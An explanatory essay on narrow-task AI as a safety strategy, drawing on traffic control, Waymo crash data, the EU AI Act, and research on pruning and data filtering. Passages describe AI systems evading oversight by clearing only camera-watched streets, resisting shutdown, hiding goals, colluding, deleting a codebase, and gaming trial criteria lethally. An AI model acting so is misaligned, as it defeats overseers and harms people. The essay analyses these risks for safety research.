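# Narrow-task AI as a safety strategy: does limiting an AI to one job limit the harm it can do?

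## What does it mean to restrict an AI to one task?

A narrow-task system is an artificial intelligence that people build, or permit, to do one kind of job, such as timing a city's traffic lights or driving a car. A general-purpose AI, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to them. Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns general-purpose systems. One proposal for reducing the danger is to use narrow-task systems wherever they are adequate, and to make them disturb as little as possible outside their job. The reasoning is that an AI that only handles traffic can only do damage in its *domain*, the part of the world its task concerns, in this case the roads.

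Restricting an AI to one task can mean limiting its goals, its knowledge, the systems it can act on, or where and when it runs. A city that buys a "narrow" traffic signal controller may be getting any of these limits, and each one can leave the other aspects unrestricted.

### A signal controller in the terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the theory on this subject uses terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error against a numerical score. An intersection of a main road and a side road is enough to introduce these terms.

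The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which here includes how many vehicles are waiting on each approach, which lights are green, and how long they have been green. An *action* is a choice the controller can make at each time step, say every five seconds. Here it can keep the current lights or switch them. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. An old-fashioned timer has a crude policy of switching after sixty seconds, however long the queues are. Training produces a complicated policy that no engineer wrote down.

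The *reward function* is the numerical score that training maximises. Suppose the engineers set the reward at step t to minus the number of vehicles waiting:

r(t) = −(vehicles waiting on the main road + vehicles waiting on the side road)

Training then searches for the policy with the highest total over time,

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less than earlier ones. With twelve vehicles waiting on the main road and three on the side road, the reward for that step is −15. A switch to the side road may make the next few rewards worse, since nobody moves during the amber, and still raise the total if it prevents a long queue ten minutes later. The score counts vehicles because sensors in the road can count them. That makes it a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the city actually wants.

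A *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step. For the traffic-light controller, this means sending no command, so the lights stay as they are. A no-op can still affect traffic. If the main road has green, each no-op lets a few more cars through and keeps the side road waiting. After an hour of no-ops, drivers on the side road would run the red light. No-ops matter for impact penalties, which subtract from the reward in proportion to how much a system changes the world. Measuring that change requires some estimate of what the world would look like if the system did nothing.

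### Four things that can be narrow

The controller's *goal* is narrow if its reward function concerns only traffic. Its *knowledge and skills* are narrow if it can do little besides time lights; *generality* usually means the range of tasks a system can do well. Its *affordances*, the actions it is physically or technically able to take, are narrow if its only outgoing connection is to the lights. Its *conditions of use* are narrow if the city runs it only at certain junctions, at certain hours, in ordinary weather. Makers of driving systems use the formal term *operational design domain* for such conditions, which are the stated roads, weather and speeds in which they intend the system to work.

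An AI can easily have a goal confined to one domain and pursue it by means outside that domain. Suppose the city gives the job to a general-purpose AI agent with an internet connection and scores it only on waiting vehicles. The goal is as narrow as before, but the agent can shorten queues in many ways besides changing the lights. It could persuade a concert hall to move its closing time, or publish false reports of roadworks so that navigation apps send drivers elsewhere. The reward function does not rule out such methods.

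If the same agent is placed behind a narrow interface, its software still contains whatever it learned about law, chemistry and persuasion, but its only output is a choice at each junction to keep the lights as they are or switch them. It cannot write to anyone. It can still do a fair amount through skilled use of the lights, because control of a thousand lights determines which districts get the queues and how long an ambulance takes to cross town. The restriction also depends entirely on the interface staying as it is. If a technician later connects the software to e-mail so that it can send fault reports, the agent can use its broad skills through e-mail without any retraining.

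A system with almost no skill can also control a great deal. A fault in a simple timer that runs every traffic light in a city could turn them all red at once.

Limits on the conditions of use depend more on people than on the software. A controller that engineers tuned on weekday traffic has the same goal, skills and connections on the night of an evacuation. A person or separate monitoring software has to detect that conditions have changed.

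### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AI safety researchers often classify systems by other properties. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, starts from the claim that risks generally increase with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. The contributors took this scheme from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre (2025, *Executive summary*) defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that has all three at levels that match or exceed top human ability.

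Examples of the scheme include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and two machines that move about on their own. Aguirre (2025), in the chapter *Engineering the future*, gives the example of a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
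| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| Hypothetical car that outdrives any human | high | low | high |
| AGI | high | high | high |

*The Singapore Consensus* describes AlphaFold and the lawn mower as easy to control. It says the car also poses "a negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality", even though the car combines two of the three properties. Aguirre seems more concerned about systems with two of the properties, which he says have wider application but higher risk and will take major efforts to manage.

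Both can be right, because they concern different harms. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A driving system that hits a pedestrian at night has done something terrible, but this is nowhere near loss of control, since its operator can switch off the whole fleet the next morning. The car's low generality is a reason to set aside the danger of losing control, but we can't use it to estimate other dangers. Aguirre compares the safer sort of AI to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, because a tool isn't necessarily safe but isn't unsafe by nature.

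The scheme is a diagram of three overlapping circles, with no scale and no threshold for "high", so it can't measure systems precisely. The signal controller rates high on autonomy, since nobody approves each change of the lights, and low on generality. Its intelligence rating depends on what it is compared with. It may do no better than a police officer at one crossing, and far better than any control room across a thousand crossings.

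The diagram also has no circle for affordances, so researchers who use the scheme have had to fit them under one of the other properties. The 2025 text pairs each property with a line of research: systems trained to lack agency, "de-generalised" systems from which developers remove risky knowledge, and systems with a cap on their competence. When contributors revised the text in 2026, they kept the diagram and the examples but described the work on autonomy as limiting an agent's ability to influence the world, chiefly by running it in a closed-off environment, or sandbox. One incident behind this change occurred in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. But a sandbox restricts affordances, and an agent inside one may plan as independently as before. It matters a good deal whether a "low autonomy" system is unable to plan independently or only unable to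 act outside its sandbox.

### Where the idea came from

The early texts each propose restricting something different, which is partly why people who agree that AI should stay "narrow" can have quite different machines in mind.

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wanted to restrict what an AI does with its conclusions. Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an institute that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, and he objected in part that it neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, but a tool then summarises the calculation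 for a person, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution, since they can usually separate it from the calculation.

In traffic control, a tool AI prints a proposed timing plan for an engineer, while an agent AI sends the plan to the lights itself. A tool AI can still have broad skills. Karnofsky imagined a "tool-AGI" with no limit on how well it could work things out, and expected it to be far safer than an AGI that acts.

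Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year that most software never shows its plans to anybody. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and factory robots do not wait for approval of each motion. He also argued that a program explaining a complicated plan must choose one explanation out of many, and that whatever criterion it uses becomes an objective that affects the reader. If the program scores explanations by how good an outcome they lead to, it may choose a false one. Often the reader could not check the plan anyway. The full reason for a chess program's move, for example, is a search through an enormous number of positions, too many for a person to check.

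The point about habits applies directly to traffic control. An engineer can approve a seasonal timing plan before it takes effect, but a controller that responds to queues every five seconds at a thousand junctions makes two hundred decisions a second, and an engineer could approve those in name only. Karnofsky allowed people to drop particular review steps in one area, the collection of new data, once it was clear that those steps worked. But each dropped step makes the tool a little more like an agent, so the distinction between tool and agent protects best where decisions are slow and a person can judge them.

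Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorted strong AIs by how they take instructions. Katja Grace (2014) lists the types in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for a reading group. An *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Tools, roughly in Karnofsky's sense, are a fourth type. An AI's type does not depend on how broad its skills are. A pocket calculator counts as an oracle, though an extremely narrow and superhuman one, and Grace notes that quite mundane AIs would count as sovereigns. A signal controller that runs unattended would also be a sovereign. Bostrom also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. If so, the choice of type determines how people supervise a strong AI but does little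 to limit what it could eventually do.

Yudkowsky later worked on genie-type AIs, which he called task-directed AI. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) poses the problem of building an AGI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. Such a system has broad skills, since the job would take chemistry, logistics and some way of dealing with the cars' many owners. Its task is limited, because a bounded amount of effort completes it and the system then has no reason to continue.

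A goal that is narrow in subject can still reward unlimited effort, which the term "narrow goal" tends to hide. "Minimise waiting at the lights" concerns only traffic, but the work never ends because there is always another second to save. "Keep the average wait under forty seconds until midnight" has the same subject, but it has a point at which the work is done.

An AI with bounded tasks might also have bounded abilities. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (2017) treats bounding the abilities as a separate problem. One obstacle it describes is that engineers do not build a general system with separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so they cannot set its abilities in the two areas at different levels.

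In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed building an AI's ability to learn first and adding knowledge last. The proposal assumes an AI that can already improve other AIs and has it produce the most compact system that can still learn well. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of compactness.) Because vocabulary and facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, the compact system contains almost none of them. Engineers then teach each copy one speciality and control what information it receives. After a job, they can restore a copy from a saved version to remove anything else it learned along the way. Fixed interfaces restrict tasks and results to the terms of the speciality, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. The design therefore limits both what each copy knows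 and what it can do.

Drexler acknowledged that it can be very hard to judge what a system might infer from the data its task requires. Vehicle counts from a city's junctions, for example, reflect office hours, school holidays and football matches, so a traffic controller might detect these patterns even if nobody taught it that such things exist. A narrow system also usually solves only part of a problem, so people will want to connect several of them. Drexler himself proposed connecting them, and in 2019 he expanded the idea into a model of advanced AI as a collection of services, but he had warned from the start that safe components can combine into a risky system.

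## Why would a single task limit the harm, and what harm remains inside it?

The argument for restricting an AI to one task has three premises.

1. A system that lacks knowledge of people, computers and institutions cannot plan against them.
2. A system with few affordances could not carry out such a plan even if it had one.
3. People can test a bounded task thoroughly and correct what goes wrong.

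If all three hold, a narrow-task system may still do damage, but the damage stays in its domain and people can stop it.

The premise about knowledge concerns what a system can represent. A traffic signal controller receives queue lengths and the state of the lights, but nothing that represents an engineer, a council budget or a power switch. Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that would resist shutdown because they couldn't reach their goals once they were off. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI weaker than the people around it would have reason to hide its goals from them. Both resisting and hiding require some model of the people who might intervene. A controller without such a model can't search for ways around those people.

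Trial and error can produce some of the same behaviour without any plan. Suppose operators watch one street by camera and override the controller whenever the queue there passes forty cars, and each override reduces the reward. Training will then favour policies that keep that street clear and let queues grow where there is no camera. An outsider might think the controller was concealing its failures, although nothing in the software refers to operators. Training can find such tricks only if they turn up often enough to affect the score, so it is unlikely to find a long scheme whose steps improve the score only at the end. Missing knowledge therefore protects well against elaborate plans but less well against simple habits that happen to defeat supervision.

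To illustrate limited affordances, Bengio and his co-authors give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They also warn that people tend to underestimate affordances. An AI in a sandbox can still influence the operators who read its output, and limiting an AI to internet access restricts it less than it may seem, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. By comparison, a controller that can only keep or switch the lights is very tightly restricted.

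Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars of agency": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, in which they include knowledge. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would address most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They propose limiting intelligence through narrow training. Developers can train a system on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model to reproduce part of what the larger one does. They give autonomous driving as an example of a narrow system that still acts as an agent, and suggest also restricting its affordances to driving.

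They write that developers cannot entirely eliminate the risks of agency even in narrow systems, but that such systems "might be operated safely" if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They also mention that several narrow AIs could collude. These points all concern loss of control; for ordinary road accidents, the argument depends mostly on testing.

Driving is unusually easy to test an AI on. Engineers can list most of what a car has to do, and a collision is an obvious failure that usually happens within seconds of the decision that caused it. They can also compare the car's performance with that of human drivers. If something goes wrong, the operator can take the cars off the road and change the software. There is no comparable list of situations for a chatbot that advises people on taxes, marriages and chemistry, and the effects of bad advice may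 take years to show.

### The crash record of driverless cars

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or a death, while its cars had three, a 95% reduction that is too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

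The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
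| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study of earlier data, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied automated cars from several companies and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit them about eight times as often as they hit other vehicles. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes that other people cause.

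Waymo calculates the human figures from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. None of its cities gets much snow, and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, which matters because crashes are more frequent late at night. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for judging what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

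Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. Suppose human drivers would average three fatal crashes over some distance. An equally dangerous fleet would still have none with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. So even a record with no fatal crashes would barely count as evidence that the fleet was safer at that distance, and a fleet that had one or two would have to drive much further before anyone could tell.

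A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In those years, companies had to report far more minor crashes to the federal government than people report to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. They judged that 22% of 736 public-road crashes reported by all companies met that test.

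On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own estimate. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

The institute's researchers used different methods from Waymo's, but both comparisons depend on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage counts. Jang found that companies' written accounts of crashes sometimes leave out facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the account didn't mention it. Researchers who classify crashes from these accounts could therefore miss some serious ones.

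Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a robotaxi has no driver to hurt and often has no passengers between trips. Jang found nobody on board in about half of the driverless crashes, and estimated that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human-driven car crashes. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Empty cars may well make the injury figures look better than they should, but they can't explain a fall of that size in airbag deployments.

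We can learn very little from this evidence about how safe other companies' cars are. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles’ blind spot* (2026), its competitors do not. Without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. Jang instead compared the share of each crash type among driverless and human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 23% and 46% as large, depending on how he defined a reportable crash. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. This approach can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars still account for 455 of the 456 crashes under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of "driverless", and 79% under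 the looser one.

Another driving system shows that narrowness alone does not make an AI safe. Autoware.Universe is an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. Like Waymo's system, it does nothing but drive. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver.

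The crash record supports the premise about testing, because it shows that a company can measure a bounded task and become very good at it. It provides much less evidence about the other two premises. No driving system so far has come close to being able to plan against its operators, so we would expect to see no such plans whether or not the restrictions would hold back a more capable AI.

### One fault in every car

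Average crash rates also don't show whether failures are likely to happen together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, while cars that run the same software share its faults.

If a thousand cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, about one car will fail each day. The chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If the whole fleet instead shares one fault, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing each day and affects every car when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but all thousand cars fail together about once every three years. A city's ambulances could easily handle the independent failures, but not a thousand in one afternoon. Real faults lie somewhere between these cases, because a fault usually affects only the cars that encounter whatever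 triggers it.

Waymo's 271 million miles can't rule out a fault of this kind, because they combine the records of every software version its cars have used. A newly installed version has almost no record of its own. The company says it checks each release against a set of safety criteria before using it, and those checks have to provide most of the assurance about a new version. Shared software also lets one update correct the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo has had to recall its cars several times, as CBT News notes. A city-wide signal controller has the same weakness and can be corrected in the same way, but every road user in the city depends on it.

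### When the domain itself is dangerous

A thought experiment from 2014 describes a narrow AI that kills most of humanity. Its task is to design medicines, and its goal is to reduce the number of people who die in a certain year, fifty years from now. It has data on human biology and the spread of disease, and no other knowledge. Its drugs must pass a regulator's trials, which the designers have encoded as a list of physical effects: patients must not die and must show some improvement over a few years. The AI finds that the most effective drug meets these requirements but later makes people sterile or kills them, because fewer people will die in that year if few are still alive.

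This AI treats passing the trial as one more physical condition that a molecule has to meet, like solubility. It never lies to anyone and needs no concept of a regulator.

The main objection is that the scenario relies on abilities from outside the AI's domain. The AI has to predict the size of the world's population decades ahead to prefer this drug, and critics doubted that a medicine designer would need to do that. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would define the goal as a total number of deaths. Epidemiologists normally measure mortality as deaths divided by population, which removes the reward for having fewer people.

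These points weaken the scenario but don't rule it out. Population size is a basic quantity in epidemiology, so an AI that learned from epidemiological data could easily include it. Changing the goal to a death rate helps, but a drug that killed frail people early would still lower the death rate in the chosen year, because the survivors would be healthier. The critics' objection to the goal itself is stronger. The scenario requires someone to ask for a result fifty years away and let the AI pursue it by any means that passes the trial. An AI asked for a compound that lowers blood pressure would have no reason to consider population.

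Another objection is that an AI with no idea of deception would describe its plan openly, so a person could read and reject it. It might do so if it had been built to explain its designs. But a narrow system could just as well produce only a chemical structure and an accurate predicted score for "mortality reduction". People would then have to work out for themselves how the drug achieved the reduction, and by assumption the AI is much better at biology than they are.

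The danger in this scenario seems to me to come more from the limits of testing than from smuggled abilities. When a driving system causes harm, the harm is usually immediate and visible. The imaginary drug harms people long after the trial has ended, when millions have taken it, so nobody can correct the mistake while it is small. Restricting an AI to one domain protects people much less if that domain contains slow, hidden and irreversible ways to hurt them.

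Specialised biology models raise a more immediate version of this concern, because a person can supply whatever the model lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, not AGI, to develop a biological weapon. Such a model might lack goals, an understanding of people and any way to act outside a laboratory computer, but its user already has these. The premises about knowledge and affordances concern what an AI could do by itself, so they give little reassurance here. The safety of such a model depends on what it can do in its speciality, who can use it, and how well the people in charge control access.

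The article accepts that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI. It also mentions that translators lost work as AI became good at languages, a different kind of harm that can happen without any malfunction. Robotaxis could take work from taxi drivers in the same way, and a lower crash rate would speed this up.

How dangerous a narrow-task system is depends heavily on the task, because "narrow" describes the range of a system's abilities rather than how much harm they can do. A program that times traffic lights and one that designs proteins may be equally narrow, but a malicious user could do far more harm with the protein designer.

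### Narrow tasks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for certain uses listed in an annex. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that one listed use is as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A system used this way is still on the list even if traffic is its only task.

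However, a provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk by showing that it meets at least one of four conditions. One condition is that the system performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories. Systems that build profiles of individuals cannot qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it intends to interpret these rules. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that the guidelines, published for consultation in May, create no new obligations.

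Under the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk class just by requiring a human to take part, or by dividing a system into small parts and claiming the exemption for each. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as a single system, and it would do the same for AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision. These rules sensibly address Drexler's worry about combining safe components.

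AI safety researchers usually call a system "narrow" when it can do few kinds of task, but in this exemption the Commission uses the word for a task that has little effect on the outcome. Driving a car is a single kind of task, but everything the system does affects somebody's safety, so it isn't a narrow procedural task in the Commission's sense. I think the Commission's sense is more useful for limiting harm.

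The harder legal question for a signal controller is whether it counts as a safety component. The EU amended the definition in July 2026. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" have no such function. A controller whose reward function counts waiting vehicles fits this second category fairly well, and its supplier would have good reason to describe it that way.

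But the new definition, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, also covers components "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people. A faulty controller that showed green to crossing traffic would clearly endanger them. A fault that only causes delays can also kill people, for example by holding ambulances in traffic for half an hour. This weakens the argument that the software only affects delays, which a supplier could make in the many cities where separate hardware blocks conflicting green lights.

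No city has to settle this yet, because the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

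## Can a capable AI be made narrow?

Engineers can build a traffic controller from traffic data alone, but for many other jobs the best system available is a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best models for mathematics and programming also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Companies that want a specialised model usually *fine-tune* a general one, which means training it further on examples of the special task. This is convenient because one general model can serve many customers, but the fine-tuned model usually keeps much of what the general model knew.

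Developers who want a capable AI to do only one job can change the model until it can do little else. Or they can leave its general knowledge and abilities intact and restrict what it is allowed to do.

### Training on one skill alone

The most direct way to make a narrow model is to train it only on its job. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task for small neural networks to show that this can fail completely. The network reads a string of 64 random zeros and ones and, without being told which positions matter, must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, a property called *parity*.

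Four extra digits act as switches. When only one switch is on, the answer depends on a group of four positions, and each switch has its own group. Finding the parity of one group is a simple skill. When all four switches are on, the network has to find the parity of all sixteen positions together, which is the combined skill. If p₁ to p₄ are the answers for the four groups, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the combined answer is

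p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. A network that already has the simple skills therefore needs only one more step.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple skills and the combined one, and another 40 on the combined skill alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks trained on the mixture learned the combined skill, typically in the first 200 million. None of the networks trained on the combined skill alone learned it, even though they had five times as many examples of it.

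Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found fifteen of the sixteen positions still gets only half its answers right, the same as guessing, so training can't improve it gradually. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the simple skills replace one infeasible search with four manageable ones. Networks with two internal layers also learned the combined skill much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). This fits the idea that one layer works out the four group answers and the next layer combines them.

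Michaud and his co-authors call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real domains. They also note that developers can often train a specialised model on data from its own domain. Their example is a self-driving car, which, unlike a chatbot, does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. So the parity result is no reason to think that a safe driving system or a good signal controller must start as a general-purpose AI. It may still be a reason to train a driving system on easy situations as well as hard ones, since merging onto a motorway in rain draws on skills that are easier to learn separately.

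*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) shows how far narrow training can go. It describes a small language model, with 37.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained only on Timoshenko beam analysis, which engineers use to calculate how beams bend. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, was 1.08, where 1 is perfect. It is incompetent at everything else, as its designers intended.

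However, its training data came from validated physical calculations, so conventional software could already do the job. The model shows that a language model can be very narrow and very accurate, but it's weaker evidence about jobs such as programming or diagnosis, for which no such software exists. Narrow training also doesn't teach a model to notice questions outside its domain. Leitão Filho and colleagues write that designers have to add a way for the model to decline them.

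### Cutting a general model down

If a model can only learn a skill through broad training, developers could train a general model and then remove its other skills. The simplest method is *pruning*, which deletes parts of a network and would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated combined skills, here called A and B. They wanted to keep A and lose B. For each neuron, they calculated how much its removal changed the network's average error on A:

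score = |error on A without the neuron − error on A with it|

They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the lowest scores. Performance on A fell quickly. A little more training could restore it, but could often restore part of B as well, even when the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing A. The two skills shared neurons, so deleting neurons could not separate them cleanly. How much the skills overlapped depended on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the deletions did remove B permanently.

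A cleaning stage before the pruning worked much better. The researchers trained the network on A for another 10,000 steps while adding a penalty to the error:

total = error on A + λ · Σ (size of each neuron's connections)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared connection strengths. The penalty pushes a neuron's connections towards zero as a group unless A needs them. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

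They also compared pruning with training a small specialist from scratch and distilling one from a larger model. On handwritten digits, the narrow task was to classify only the even ones with at least 97% accuracy. Pruned networks needed fewer examples than the others of the same size, and only they could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 internal neurons.

The language-model comparison used Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and then training it briefly on Python gave better predictions than either alternative for a given model size and amount of data. The comparison counts only the additional data, not what was used to train the general model in the first place. The result is therefore useful to developers who already have such a model, but it provides little information about the total resources needed to make a specialist.

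It also doesn't show that the pruned language models had become narrow. The researchers tested them only on Python, and acknowledge this as a gap. Another of their results gives reason to doubt that the models were narrow. After the additional training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If the model had stored its Python skill and its knowledge of Roman history in separate places, choosing which neurons to delete should have worked better than deleting them at random.

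It is still unclear whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or relies on a single general way of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should eventually be able to extract one and leave the others behind. If they all depend on the same general reasoning, a specialist as strong as the original at one task might need most of the original model.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

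Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a subject by filtering unwanted material out of its training text. A language model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training data. For others, they hid only the medical tokens, so a news story with one sentence about a disease lost only that sentence.

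Hiding tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model, when asked about bone cysts, replied that they "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered results in biology, but results in the other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably suffer.

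The models could also learn the limits of their knowledge. After training to decline health questions, a token-filtered model declined them twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for larger models and a more dangerous subject. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9.5% of documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the more elaborate version of their filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

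Narrowness works as a safety measure only if it lasts. If a city trains a model further on its own records every year, for example, that training should not bring back the missing skills. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by training their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing about the removed subject. Another safeguard, which developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's processing of unwanted topics, quickly stopped working under the same training.

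That rival method is a form of *unlearning*, in which a model acquires knowledge and developers then suppress it. Models that have unlearned a subject tend to relearn it much sooner than models that never saw it can learn it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried suppressing knowledge during pretraining instead. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

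They then measured how much medical text each model had to study before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the figures for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
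| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. At the largest size, suppression also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or unlearning did.

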